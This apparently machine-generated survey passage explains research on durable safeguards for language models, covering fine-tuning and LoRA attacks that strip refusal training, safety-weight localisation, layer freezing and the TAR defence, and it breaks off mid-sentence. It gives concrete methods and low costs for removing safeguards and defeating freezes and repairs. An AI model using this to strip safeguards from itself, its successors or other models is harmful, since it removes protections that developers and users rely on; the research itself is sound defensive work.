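# Designing model components that later optimization cannot alter

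## What it means to keep part of a model fixed

Most AI models keep changing after their developers finish them. A company may adapt a chatbot to its customers, a hobbyist may retrain a downloaded model on new text, and an AI system may help train its successor. Developers want some components to remain unaltered through these changes, especially safeguards, which are the parts or properties of a system meant to prevent harmful use or behaviour. Researchers study this under the names tamper resistance, durable safeguards and training-time safety. Most of their experiments use large language models, the neural networks behind chatbots.

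### How training changes a network

A neural network is a long calculation with adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters. A language model takes in text as lists of numbers. Each layer multiplies its input by a grid of weights (a weight matrix), applies a simple nonlinear function and passes the result on. The model's final output is a probability for every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. The file that stores the weights doesn't label which ones produce safe behaviour.

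Training sets the weights by gradient descent. A loss function measures how far the network's output lies from the wanted output on a batch of examples. The gradient of the loss gives, for each weight, how much the loss would rise if that weight rose slightly, and the training program moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss:

θ ← θ − η ∇L(θ)

Here θ stands for all the weights together, L for the loss, and η for the learning rate, which sets the size of each update, or step. The rule has no term for what a weight did before, so if a weight that supports a refusal also raises the loss on the new examples, the update changes it.

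Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on new data. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, write it as a search for the change Δθ that minimises

Σ −log p(aᵢ | sᵢ, uᵢ ; θ + Δθ)

where s is the system prompt (the standing instructions), u the user's message and a the wanted answer. The sum runs over the new dataset and nothing else. Whatever safety work the developer did earlier enters only through θ, the starting point.

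Changing every weight of a large model is expensive, and each customer ends up with a full copy. For GPT-3, with its 175 billion parameters, that soon becomes impractical. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed a cheaper way that is now very common. A low-rank adapter leaves the original matrix W₀ alone and adds the product of two thin matrices, so that a layer computes

h = W₀x + BAx

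and training updates only A and B. Since B starts at zero, the adapted model begins exactly where the original stood. On GPT-3 the method cut the number of trainable parameters by up to 10,000 times, and in one configuration it shrank the file to save for each task from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. The user can keep the adapter as a separate file or add BA into W₀ for good.

Refusal training, the usual safeguard inside a language model, also works by adjusting the weights through gradient descent. Developers fine-tune the model on harmful requests paired with refusals, or collect human ratings of its answers and train it towards the ones people preferred. Later gradient descent can change those weights again. In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024) call a safeguard "durable" only if changes to the weights cannot remove it, or can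 remove it only with much more difficulty. They judge that ordinary refusal training fails this standard, since a few steps of fine-tuning are enough to remove it.

### Numbers, behaviour and enforcement

"Fixed" can mean three things. The weights are fixed if a chosen set of them has the same values after later training as before. The behaviour is fixed if the model still responds as it did, and in particular still refuses the requests it used to refuse. The enforcement is fixed if the systems around the model stay in force, including filters on inputs and outputs, permission checks, and the program that selects which weights to load. Fixed weights are the easiest to verify, because a program can compare two files, but the developer usually cares about behaviour.

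Holding numbers still does not hold behaviour still, and a network with two weights is enough to show it:

y = b · a · x

When *a* = *b* = 1, the network *y* = *abx* returns its input, which we will call the safe behaviour. We then freeze *a*, so that training cannot change it, and train the network towards *y* = −*x* on the single example *x* = 1, with the loss ½(*y* + 1)². Because *a* is 1, the gradient for *b* is *b* + 1. At a learning rate of 0.5, *b* goes from 1 to 0, then to −0.5, −0.75 and −0.875, approaching −1. An auditor who inspects *a* after training will find it unchanged, even though the network now returns approximately the negative of its input. Freezing *a* protects the behaviour only if no trainable weight elsewhere can cancel its contribution, and a large network has many weights that might.

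The converse fails too. Set a = 2 and b = ½, and both numbers have changed while every output stays the same.

A small program that runs after the network and blocks negative outputs would add enforcement to the toy. Retraining b still leaves a intact and flips the network's behaviour, but no negative number reaches the user. The protection then depends on whether the person who retrained b can also delete the program.

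LoRA is the two-weight example at full scale, with W₀ as a and the adapter as b. Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish (2023), in *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B*, applied it to Meta's chat model, storing the original weights at reduced precision to save memory. With one graphics processor and less than $200, they cut the refusal rate to about 1% on two tests of harmful requests, and the model kept its scores on two tests of general ability. *Badllama 3* (2024) reports removing the safety training from the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 in 45 minutes for under $2.50. The result fits in an adapter file of less than 100 megabytes, which anyone can attach to their own copy of the model without editing the downloaded weights.

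### Who does the later training

How much any of this matters depends on who runs the later optimization and what they can reach.

Fine-tuning can weaken a model's safeguards even when the customer only wants better performance on some task. In 2023, Qi and colleagues found that fine-tuning Llama-2 and GPT-3.5 Turbo on ordinary instruction-following datasets such as Alpaca and Dolly made the models more willing to carry out harmful instructions, though less so than deliberate attacks did. They suggest that the model may forget its earlier safety training as it learns something else, or that training for helpfulness may conflict with harmlessness. They give the example of a tutor for high-school pupils whose developers trust the original model's safety and never test whether fine-tuning has weakened it. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) classifies this loss of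 safety as an accident risk.

A customer of a provider's fine-tuning service uploads a dataset, the provider trains the model on its own machines, and the customer can use the result but never sees the weights. A hostile customer therefore controls little except the data. In the OpenAI service that Qi and colleagues tested, the only adjustable setting was the number of passes over the data. Even so, ten harmful examples, costing less than $0.20, were enough to make GPT-3.5 Turbo answer nearly any harmful request. A different set of ten examples with no openly toxic content had much the same effect, which is a problem for providers that rely on screening uploads. *Jailbreak-Tuning* (2025) found that a related attack entirely removed the safeguards of the strongest fine-tunable models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

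OpenAI closed self-serve fine-tuning to organizations that hadn't used it before on May 7, 2026, and remaining customers will be unable to start new jobs from January 6, 2027, according to its *Deprecations* page. Other companies still offer fine-tuning. Google Cloud's *Tune Gemini models by using supervised fine-tuning* explains how customers can train Gemini models, and Thinking Machines opened its Tinker service to general use in December 2025, according to SiliconANGLE's *Thinking Machines makes its Tinker AI fine-tuning service generally available* (2025).

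A provider's controls don't restrict someone who has the model's weights. Usually this is because the model is open-weight, meaning anyone can download and change its weights, but the same is true of someone who steals them. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) point out that such a person can easily switch off any filter that ships with the model, and that the developer has no reliable way to recall copies. They count thousands of open-weight text models that people have fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards. Protection therefore has to be in the weights themselves. Even then, they expect that enough fine-tuning on enough data will undo any model's safeguards, so the practical aim is to make harmful tampering laborious. In this literature, tampering includes changing a model's internal activations while it runs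 as well as changing its weights.

The remaining case is a system that edits its own code, updates its own weights or runs the training of its successor. Even if nobody wants a safeguard gone, a change that raises the score the system optimizes may weaken the safeguard by accident, or may raise the score by weakening a safeguard that was holding it down. Protection in this case depends on write access, meaning which weights, files and settings the system's own processes can alter.

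### Accidents and attackers

Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, distinguish a safety regime from a security regime. In the safety regime there is no adversary, and a model is made to resist training to prevent accidental misuse. The security regime has motivated attackers with varying skill and budgets. Qi and colleagues made nearly the same distinction in 2024, between an average-case and a worst-case problem.

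The two regimes require different evidence. In the safety regime, a defence that survives ordinary fine-tuning at ordinary settings is useful even if it sometimes fails. In the security regime, one working attack may be enough to defeat a defence, because the attacker can share the finished adapter with everyone else. Customers and holders of weights belong to the security regime if they are hostile and to the safety regime otherwise. A self-modifying system is harder to classify because, even without malice, it could try so many changes that it finds one that defeats the defence, much as a patient attacker would.

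Even in the security regime, nobody defends against every attack. Rosati and colleagues exclude attackers who can afford to train a model from scratch or to distil one, which means training a new model on the old one's outputs. Qi and colleagues recommend that developers state such limits, as makers of safes do. A TL-15 rating, for example, certifies that a safe can withstand 15 minutes of attack by an expert with a limited set of common burglary tools.

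### Measuring durability

The most direct measure is the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that a model answers after an attack. In 2023, Qi and colleagues gave each model 330 harmful instructions from 11 categories, had GPT-4 grade every reply from 1 to 5, and reported the share that received a 5. This rate describes the model after one particular attack and doesn't measure how hard the attack was.

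Researchers measure the amount of later training in steps, tokens, computing time or money. Steps are the most common unit, but they are hard to compare across studies because 1,000 steps on batches of 64 examples use twice as much data as 1,000 steps on batches of 32. Results also depend on who runs the tests. Casper and colleagues note that papers proposing defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of hostile training examples, while outside testers find that the best methods hold for only several hundred steps.

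Resistance to tampering is easier to interpret when measured in money, but it looks less impressive. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) filtered dangerous material out of the training data for models of about 7 billion parameters, and the models resisted 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens of hostile fine-tuning. The forum essay *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit* estimates that those 10,000 steps would cost about $200. The essay also notes that no attacker will pay more to remove a safeguard than to train the same model without one. For Evo 2, a 40-billion-parameter model of DNA sequences, that limit is roughly $10 million, and it falls every year as computing gets cheaper.

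These numbers mean little unless the model stays useful. An attack that makes a model comply with every request but destroys most of its knowledge has a perfect success rate, yet the attacker gains very little. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) therefore count an attack as successful only if harmful compliance rises while the score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, drops by no more than 10% of its starting value. When they removed that condition and chose training settings for harmfulness alone, the MMLU-Pro score of one model, Qwen3-8B, fell from 59% to 18%.

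The condition binds the defender as well, since a model that knows nothing is also safe. Dahlgren and Muhamed (2026), in *TamperTest*, build this into a single score. At each checkpoint t during an attack they multiply safety (the error rate on questions about hazardous biology) by capability (the average score on three general tests), and then add up the product over the whole attack:

TRI = ∫₀ᵀ Safety(t) · Capability(t) dt

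With safety at 0.9 and capability at 0.2, the product is 0.18, half of what a model with 0.6 on both would get, so keeping a model safe by ruining its capability earns a low score. Integrating over the attack also distinguishes a model that resists for 400 steps from one that fails at step 50, which a tester who looks only at the end would miss.

### Five views

The literature describes five approaches to making a safeguard last. The first is to freeze the parameters that carry safe behaviour and let customers train the rest. The second, used in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024), is to train the weights in advance so that later harmful training fails or takes much longer. The third, used in *Deep Ignorance*, is to keep dangerous knowledge out of the weights from the start, so that an attacker who removes the model's refusals finds little of that knowledge. The fourth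 is to put the safeguard outside the trainable weights, where later training has no permission to write. The fifth is cryptographic. The provider publishes a weight commitment, a short value that binds it to one exact set of weights, and then proves that those weights produced a given answer.

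## Freezing the parameters that carry safe behaviour

The first approach assumes that refusals come from a small, identifiable part of the network. If they do, a developer can freeze that part and let customers train the rest. The training program sets the gradient of the frozen weights to zero, so updates don't change them. The model can still learn the customer's task with the remaining weights, and nobody has to repeat the safety training.

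Li and Kim (2024), in *Superficial Safety Alignment Hypothesis*, argue that the part of a model that carries safe behaviour should be small. A model that can carry out a harmful request already has the knowledge and reasoning to do it. In their view, safety training adds only a choice between complying and refusing, along with a few stock refusals, and this choice should not need much of the network. Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, also found that the part was small, but they saw its size as a weakness that may explain why fine-tuning removes the safeguard so easily.

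### Finding the weights

Wei and colleagues studied Llama-2-chat in its 7-billion and 13-billion-parameter versions. They borrowed a score called SNIP from research on pruning, which makes networks smaller by deleting weights that contribute little. For a weight w and an example x, the score is

I(w, x) = | w · ∂L(x)/∂w |

Deleting a weight w changes it by −w, so multiplying w by its gradient estimates how much the deletion would change the loss. A weight of 0.5 with a gradient of 0.02 scores 0.01, while a weight of 2 with a gradient of 0.001 scores 0.002, so on this example the network depends more on the smaller weight.

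They averaged the score over two datasets. The safety dataset paired 420 harmful instructions from AdvBench, a public test set, with refusals from the 7-billion-parameter model. For the utility dataset, they took ordinary instructions and answers from Alpaca and removed anything related to safety.

The safety score alone picks out too much. When Wei and colleagues deleted the top-scoring weights, the 7-billion-parameter model stopped refusing, but its average accuracy on six general tests also fell, from 0.58 to about 0.35. A model has to understand a request before it can refuse it, so refusals and ordinary answers share many weights. They therefore used a set difference:

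S(p, q) = Sˢ(q) − Sᵘ(p)

Here Sˢ(q) is the top q% of weights by safety score, counted within each row of a weight matrix, and Sᵘ(p) is the top p% by utility score. A weight stays in the set if refusals depend on it heavily and ordinary answers do not. Deleting less than 3% of the weights, chosen this way, raised the attack success rate to nearly 100%, while accuracy stayed above 0.5.

They compared this with probing, which trains a simple classifier on a network's internal activations. For more than half of the model's attention heads (components that move information between tokens), the classifier told harmful from harmless instructions with over 95% accuracy. Yet deleting the heads with the most accurate classifiers removed fewer refusals than deleting the set-difference weights, for the same loss in the model's accuracy. Many parts of the model therefore contain information about harmfulness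 but do little to produce refusals.

Li and Kim worked with larger units, namely whole neurons and input channels. In Llama-2-7B-Chat they classed 1.3% of units as serving safety alone. Deleting these raised the average attack success rate from 10% to 66% and lowered general accuracy by little more than a point. About 70% of the units served both safety and utility, which makes it doubtful that the two can be cleanly separated. *Understanding and Enhancing Safety Mechanisms of LLMs via Safety-Specific Neuron* (Zhao et al., 2025) addresses this overlap in training by separating the safety neurons from the "foundation neurons", so that later fine-tuning for a task does less damage to safety.

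### A band of middle layers

In *Safety Layers in Aligned Large Language Models*, Li, Yao and colleagues (2025) look for whole layers that carry safe behaviour. They paired harmless questions with either another harmless question or a malicious one, and measured how similar the two questions' hidden states (the lists of numbers one layer passes to the next) were at each layer. According to Baek's seminar slides on the paper, the two kinds of pair begin to differ clearly in the middle layers of safety-trained models, while the corresponding models without safety training show no such gap.

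Safety-trained models sometimes refuse harmless questions that contain an alarming verb, such as how to kill a process on a computer. Li, Yao and colleagues used these mistaken refusals to find the edges of the band of layers that matter for safety. They multiplied the weights in a range of layers by a factor above 1 and counted the refusals as they widened the range. Adding a layer from the band increased refusals, while adding one from outside it weakened the effect. The resulting bands were layers 6 to 12 in Llama-3-8B-Instruct, 6 to 14 in Llama-2-7b-chat, 6 to 11 in gemma-2b-it and 11 to 15 in Phi-3-mini.

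Li, Yao and colleagues' defence, Safely Partial-Parameter Fine-Tuning (SPPFT), blocks the gradients to the band of layers and trains the others as usual. They report that it preserved safety much better than full fine-tuning, with similar performance on the customer's task and less computation. Baek criticises them for testing few models, using a private dataset of 721 items, and not trying strong and varied attacks.

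### Freezing under ordinary fine-tuning

Wei and colleagues tested the idea themselves, with discouraging results. They froze the weights with the highest safety scores and fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-chat on Alpaca. With nothing frozen, 10 examples raised the attack success rate to 53% and 100 examples raised it to 94%. Freezing 9.6% of the weights, about three times the share that the set difference had isolated, left the rates at 52% and 94%. Freezing 67% lowered them to 23% and 89%. They reported that freezing counteracted the damage only with 10 examples and more than half of the weights frozen. The training examples were harmless, so this failure can occur without an attacker.

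They suggest that fine-tuning creates new pathways around the frozen weights. The SNIP score could not have ruled this out because it estimates the effect of removing one weight while every other weight stays fixed. Fine-tuning changes the other weights, as it did in the two-weight network y = b·a·x.

Li and Kim got better results from a similar experiment. They froze the safety-only units and the most important of the shared ones, about 7.5% of all units, and then trained the model on Alpaca or Dolly. They tested it with the harmful instructions from Qi and colleagues' 2023 experiments and counted the replies that GPT-4 gave its worst grade.

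| Model and training data | Before | Fine-tuned, no freeze | 7.5% of units frozen | All safety-only and shared units frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat, Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% | 7.2% | 4.5% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat, Dolly | 0.3% | 18.8% | 10.6% | 9.0% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Alpaca | 3.0% | 23.0% | 19.4% | 18.7% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Dolly | 3.0% | 37.2% | 28.2% | 23.6% |

The freeze roughly halved the harm on Llama 2 but helped much less on Llama 3, even though Li and Kim also froze the first 12 layers of that model to save compute. Their findings may differ from those of Wei and colleagues partly because fine-tuning did less damage in their experiment. With nothing frozen, fine-tuning on Alpaca raised the attack success rate on AdvBench to only 5.3%, whereas Wei and colleagues saw 94% after 100 examples.

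Li and Kim also showed that freezing weights is not enough by itself to preserve safe behaviour. LoRA leaves every original weight unchanged, so it is in one sense the most complete freeze possible. Yet after training on Alpaca with LoRA, 25.2% of replies got the worst grade, compared with 16.1% after full fine-tuning. They take this as evidence that their own freeze works because it picks the right units.

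### Freezing against harmful examples

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*, tested a case that the earlier work had left open, in which the attacker has harmful training examples and knows which layers the defender has frozen. They chose the frozen layers by activation patching, a stricter method than using a score or a similarity.

Activation patching copies a hidden state from one run of a network into another to see which behaviour comes with it. Lee and colleagues attacked a model by fine-tuning it on harmful requests paired with harmful answers. They then ran the original and attacked models on the same text and, at one layer, replaced the attacked model's hidden state with the original's for the prompt and every token of the reply. The layers above the patch still used the attacked weights. If refusals return, those layers can still produce a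 refusal when given the original model's hidden state, so the damage that matters lies at or below the patch. Repeating the test at each layer shows the depth at which refusals return.

Refusals returned abruptly in Llama-3.1-8B. With layers numbered from 0, a patch at layer 12 left the refusal rate between 0.00 and 0.05, and a patch at layer 15 brought it to between 0.77 and 0.91. Earlier attacks had put the transition at about layer 17. Lee and colleagues therefore froze layers 0 to 17, which covers both estimates, and let the attacker train an adapter on the rest. They also froze five other models, each up to its measured depth. Each attack used 100 harmful examples. The ranges below cover three training runs, and the last two columns give the share of replies labelled unsafe by Llama Guard, a separate model that classifies harmful text.

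| Model | Layers frozen | Refusal before attack | Refusal after attack, with freeze | Unsafe, no freeze | Unsafe, with freeze |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 18 of 32 | 0.92–0.96 | 0.00–0.01 | 0.94–0.98 | 0.89–0.92 |
| Tulu-3-8B | 16 of 32 | 0.99–1.00 | 0.00–0.03 | 0.89–0.94 | 0.53–0.74 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 17 of 32 | 0.99–1.00 | 0.00–0.02 | 0.84–0.94 | 0.49–0.72 |
| OLMo-2-13B | 21 of 40 | 0.99–1.00 | 0.00–0.01 | 0.89–0.95 | 0.23–0.63 |
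| Qwen2.5-14B | 32 of 48 | 0.97–0.99 | 0.00 | 0.92–0.98 | 0.65–0.84 |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 40 of 48 | 0.91–0.93 | 0.00–0.01 | 0.87–0.96 | 0.70–0.86 |

The freeze did nothing to preserve refusals at this dose. The adapter doesn't explain this result, since full fine-tuning of Llama with the same layers frozen also ended with a refusal rate of 0.00 to 0.01.

Lee and colleagues then tried SPPFT's published bands on the four models for which Li, Yao and colleagues had located them. Refusal fell from above 0.92 before the attack to between 0.00 and 0.19 after it. They could not distinguish the published band from an equally wide band elsewhere in the network on any of the four models. They attribute the difference from the original results to training data, saying the original experiments used ordinary instructions or backdoor data (examples that tie bad behaviour to a hidden trigger). Baek's slides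 also list a harmful-data test among those experiments, so the data may not be the whole explanation.

### Where the damage went

A second round of patching showed that the attack had moved the transition to later layers. With layers 0 to 17 of Llama frozen, patches at layers 18, 21 and 24 restored almost no refusals, and the transition came at layer 27 or 28. When Lee and colleagues froze everything up to layer 23, it came at layer 29 or later. When they froze only layers 0 to 5, it stayed at layer 15, because the attacker could still modify the original site. In the other five models, the transition also ended up above the frozen boundary, by two layers in some and as many as nine in one.

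They checked the result in reverse by copying hidden states from the attacked Llama into the original model. At layers 28, 30 and 31, this lowered refusal from at least 0.93 to 0.00. At the same layers, copying hidden states from a model with a harmless adapter left refusal at 0.70 or higher.

Comparing the two attacks shows that locating a behaviour is different from defending it. The unrestricted attack also changed the layers above 17, but those changes did not prevent refusals once layer 15 supplied a sound hidden state. Under the freeze, changes in the upper layers alone were enough to prevent them. Patching had correctly found where the first attack did its damage, but a defender needs to know every place where some attack could do it, and that cannot be learned from a single attacked model. Lee and colleagues mention a precedent from research on editing facts in language models, where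 the layer that tracing identifies as the site of a fact is not the best layer for changing it.

A result from Lee and colleagues bears on the claim that the middle layers recognise malicious questions. They trained a probe on the original models to separate harmful from harmless prompts, then applied it unchanged to the attacked models. It still ranked most harmful prompts above harmless ones, even though the attacked models had stopped refusing. An attack can therefore succeed without destroying the recognition, so protecting the layers that perform it may not stop the attack. Models that had received no safety training separated the prompts almost as well. This seems to conflict with the finding of Li, Yao and colleagues that the gap appears only after safety training, though a trained classifier can detect differences that a plain similarity measure misses.

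An attack can succeed by training very few layers. On four of the six models, refusal fell to 0.13 or lower when the attacker could train only the last layer. The two OLMo models were exceptions. With one trainable layer, OLMo-2-7B kept refusal at 0.66 to 0.73, and OLMo-2-13B kept it at 0.90 or higher with no replies that Llama Guard labelled unsafe. But a customer who can train only one layer out of 40 may not be able to teach the model much. The position of the trainable layers also matters, because training four layers at the bottom of the network was enough to bring refusal down to 0.32 or lower on all six models. SPPFT's bands all start at layer 6 or higher, so they leave those bottom layers trainable.

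### What a freeze does protect against

Refusal rates somewhat understate the freeze's benefit. Lee and colleagues counted a coherent reply as a refusal only if it contained one of a fixed list of phrases, such as "I cannot". With the layers frozen, Llama Guard labelled fewer replies unsafe on all six models. Freezing the same number of layers at the other end of the network had almost no such effect. Many of the extra safe replies restate the request and then object to it. For example, when asked for a program to steal a company's data, the frozen Llama model replied that such a program would be illegal and unethical. Across the six models, the share of replies that Llama Guard labelled safe despite containing no standard refusal rose from 7% to 30%. The gain was largest on OLMo-2-13B and small on Llama, where about nine replies in ten were still unsafe.

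With fewer harmful examples, the freeze worked by either measure. Five examples cut an unprotected Llama's refusal rate to 0.05 or less, while the frozen version stayed at 0.91 to 0.96. The frozen Llama's refusal rate was still high at 10 examples but had collapsed by 25. With 25 examples, OLMo-2-7B's rate remained high, and Tulu and Qwen kept part of their refusals.

Lee and colleagues also tested the freeze on mostly legitimate datasets, which a provider is more likely to receive from a customer. They trained Llama on 100 examples and varied the harmful share. At 5%, the frozen model kept refusal at 0.74 to 0.92, compared with 0.10 or less without the freeze, and it learned the legitimate task nearly as well. At 15%, refusal fell to between 0.08 and 0.14. Every mixture contained 100 examples, so the experiment doesn't show whether the outcome depends on the share of harmful examples or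 their number. If it depends on the number, the freeze may fail on a dataset of 10,000 examples that is 5% harmful, because 500 harmful examples are far more than it withstood here.

Lee and colleagues conclude that the freeze protects a customer whose data is slightly contaminated by accident, but doesn't protect against anyone who chooses the amount of harmful data. This places it in the safety regime described in the previous section. Even there, Wei and colleagues' results with harmless data show that whether the freeze helps can depend on which weights are frozen and on the training settings.

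A provider that sees the finished update can also try to repair it. Lee and colleagues removed the two directions along which the update changed each weight matrix most. This restored refusal to at least 0.76 on four models after short attacks that altered only the attention weights. Longer training weakened the repair on Llama, where it recovered only about a third of the original refusals after eight passes over the data. An attacker who knew about the repair and spread the change over more directions defeated it completely.

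Knowing which layers matter for safety may be more useful for screening training data than for freezing parameters. The method in *Layer-Aware Representation Filtering* (2025) finds safety-sensitive layers and uses their hidden states to identify training examples likely to weaken safety, including examples that look harmless. Removing those examples before fine-tuning reduced the loss of safety. With this method, the layers don't have to stay fixed, but someone has to inspect the data before training starts.

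### Why a freeze does not bind someone who holds the weights

All of these results assume that the freeze is enforced. Lee and colleagues explicitly assume that the defender is a provider who controls the training run and can deny the customer access to some parameters. The freeze is a setting in the provider's training program and is not stored in the weights file. Anyone who has the file can therefore train every layer, and an attacker has no reason to keep any of them frozen.

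Publishing the location of the safeguard may even help such a person. Wei and colleagues removed refusals from Llama-2-chat without fine-tuning, by deleting the weights they had identified. They judged the added risk to be small because Meta had already released a version of the model without safety training and because fine-tuning attacks already required few resources. As one direction for future work, they propose building models whose safety-critical weights are hard to isolate.

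## Training weights so that later training fails

The second approach tries to make the released weights a bad starting point for an attacker. Someone who has downloaded a model decides which weights to train, on what data and for how long, but the developer chooses the weights they start from. Before release, the developer simulates harmful fine-tuning, or estimates its effect, and adjusts the weights until such training fails or takes much longer. Ordinary use and ordinary fine-tuning should still work.

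Researchers often picture the loss as a landscape over all possible weight settings, with gradient descent moving downhill from its starting point. Two models that give the same answers can start at different points, so the same thousand steps of training can leave them far apart. The developer looks for a starting point from which training doesn't lead to a model that is useful for causing harm.

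### Self-destructing models and the immunization conditions

Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues (2022) proposed "task blocking" in *Self-Destructing Models*, which means training a model so that it gives an attacker no advantage over starting from scratch. They tested this by fine-tuning the model and a randomly initialised network on the same small set of harmful examples. The blocking works if the released model ends up no better than the other network.

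Their algorithm, meta-learned adversarial censoring (MLAC), has two nested loops. In the inner loop, a copy of the model trains on the harmful task for K steps. The outer loop measures how well the copy performs after each step and changes the original weights to make it perform worse:

θ ← θ − η ∇( ℓ_desired(θ) − (1/K) Σₖ ℓ_harmful(θₖ) )

Here θₖ stands for the copy's weights after k steps of simulated attack. The minus sign before the sum means the update raises the harmful loss while lowering the loss on the task the developer wants to keep.

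In a small experiment, Henderson and colleagues tried to keep a tiny version of BERT, an early language model, able to identify professions from biographies but not gender. They replaced all pronouns with "they" because gender was otherwise too easy to learn. The simulated attacker could try 50 combinations of fine-tuning settings, but did about as well with a random network as with the blocked model. Penalising the harmful task without simulating any training (K = 0) gave no protection. With K = 16, the blocked model stayed near the random network's level even when the attacker trained for up to 1,000 steps.

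*Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* (2024) set out four conditions for a successful defence. The main one is resistance. If f measures harmfulness and φ is the highest level the developer accepts, strong resistance requires

f(θₜ) ≤ φ for every number of training steps t

while weak resistance requires only that attackers run out of budget before they cross φ. The second condition, stability, is that the defended model performs about as well as the original on harmless tasks. Generalization means that the defence also works against harmful examples the developer didn't have. Trainability means that the model learns harmless tasks about as quickly as before. The paper treats trainability as optional, but warns that without it many people would want to undo the defence for innocent reasons.

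It also recommends methods with theoretical guarantees, such as a lower bound on the number of examples needed to undo the defence. SpecDef, a later method, is designed to guarantee slow learning. The evidence of resistance for the three methods described below (TAR, representation noising and SEAM) comes from experiments.

### Resisting an attack or collapsing under it

An attacker needs a model that is both harmful and capable, so a defence can be designed to prevent either. *A Few Steps Further* (Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues, 2026) divides fifteen defences into two groups on this basis. "Anchoring" defences are designed to keep the loss on harmful answers high during an attack, so that the model still can't or won't give them. "Self-destruction" defences may let that loss fall, but are designed to make the model's general ability fall with it.

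Despite their name, Henderson's "self-destructing" models are classed as anchoring by Zloczower and colleagues, because the training method, MLAC, blocks the harmful task but doesn't train the model to lose its other abilities under attack. They also class TAR and representation noising as anchoring, and SEAM as self-destruction.

### TAR

Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR), which Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues introduced in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, applies the nested loops to a chat model with 8 billion parameters. The developer first installs an ordinary safeguard, which doesn't have to resist tampering. To restrict hazardous knowledge, for example, this step pushes the model's internal activations on hazardous text towards random vectors. The second phase repeats these steps:

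1. Copy the current weights and fine-tune the copy on hazardous data for 64 steps, as an attacker would.
2. At regular points along the way, compute a tamper-resistance loss, which is low if the safeguard still works in the attacked copy.
3. Compute a retain loss on the original weights, which is low if ordinary ability is intact.
4. Update the original weights to lower both losses, and discard the copy.

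The objective is to find the θ that minimises

λ_TR · E[ L_TR(attack(θ)) ] + λ_retain · L_retain(θ)

where E is an average over the simulated attacks and the two λs set the relative importance of resistance and ability. The retain loss has two parts:

L_retain(θ) = L_LM(θ, x) + ‖h_θ(x) − h_θ₀(x)‖²

L_LM is the usual next-token loss on ordinary text x. The other part penalises differences between the hidden states h and those of θ₀, the model at the start of this phase.

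Computing the exact gradient would require tracing how each original weight affected all 64 steps of the attack, which is impractical for a large model. TAR instead computes the gradient at the attacked weights and applies it directly to the original ones, as if the attack's changes to the weights did not depend on their original values.

The results depended heavily on the choice of L_TR. MLAC raises the attacker's loss, but when Tamirisa and colleagues tried this on a language model, the loss rose sharply in the first few steps of the simulated attack and stayed low in the later ones. For hazardous knowledge they therefore maximise entropy, which measures how evenly the model spreads its probability over the possible next tokens. An attacker has to concentrate probability on the right tokens, so if the spread is still nearly even after the attack, the attacker has made little progress.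 For refusals they use a loss that is low when the attacked model still prefers a refusal to a harmful answer.

They tested the method on Llama-3-8B-Instruct with WMDP, a multiple-choice test used as a proxy for hazardous knowledge, where random guessing would score 25%. They ran 26 fine-tuning attacks in biosecurity and 24 in each of the other two domains, most of them 500 steps long. They measured general ability with MMLU, a broad knowledge test, leaving out the subjects related to the hazardous domain.

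| Domain | Hazardous questions, undefended | Hazardous questions, TAR before attack | Hazardous questions, TAR after attacks | General ability, undefended | General ability, TAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | 70.5% | 28.1% | 35.2% | 67.3% | 54.7% |
| Chemical security | 47.8% | 28.4% | 27.1% | 68.2% | 56.5% |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4% | 23.6% | 28.6% | 68.2% | 60.7% |

TAR was a large improvement on the other defences in the biosecurity test, the best of which averaged 61.3% after the attacks. However, it reduced general ability by between 7.5 and 12.6 points. In biosecurity, the initial safeguard alone accounted for more than half of the loss, bringing general ability down to 59.7%. Raising λ_TR from 1 to 4 added resistance, lowering the score on hazardous questions after attacks from 39.9% to 35.2%, but it also lowered general ability from 62.5% to 54.7%.

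TAR was much less effective at preserving refusals. After five kinds of fine-tuning attack, the average attack success rate was 63.9%, compared with 72.5% for the ordinary model. The defended model scored 6.3 on MT-Bench, a test of conversation, down from 8.1.

Tamirisa and colleagues varied the inner loop from 8 to 64 steps and found that training with longer simulations delayed a real attacker for longer. Resistance was less consistent against some attacks that used adapters or unfamiliar learning rates. A two-stage attack missing from an early version of the training brought the biosecurity score back up to 58.7%. Once the simulations included a short version of that attack, the score after the full attack was 29.7%. Developers can patch a weakness this way only before the weights are public.

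After Qi and colleagues reported that TAR's resistance varied with the order of the training data, Tamirisa and colleagues found that a software library had been overriding their random seeds, so their test attacks had used data orders that the simulated attacks had already covered. After they fixed the error, TAR still resisted nearly all their attacks at 500 steps, but at 1,000 steps its resistance depended on the data order.

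When a TAR model's hazardous score stayed low after an attack, its general ability was low too. Tamirisa and colleagues accept this loss when it falls on an attacker, but they acknowledge that an honest user whose data contains some hazardous material could also end up with a poor model. Clean data did not cause this problem. Fine-tuning the biosecurity model on economics texts raised its economics score from 59.7% to 64.7%, while its hazardous score rose only from 28.1% to 30.1%.

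### Representation noising

Rosati, Wehner and colleagues (2024), in *Representation Noising*, protect the model without simulating an attack. They start from evidence that safety training leaves harmful capabilities in place and merely routes around them, which would explain why fine-tuning recovers them so quickly. Their method tries to remove the information that such a recovery would use, by minimising

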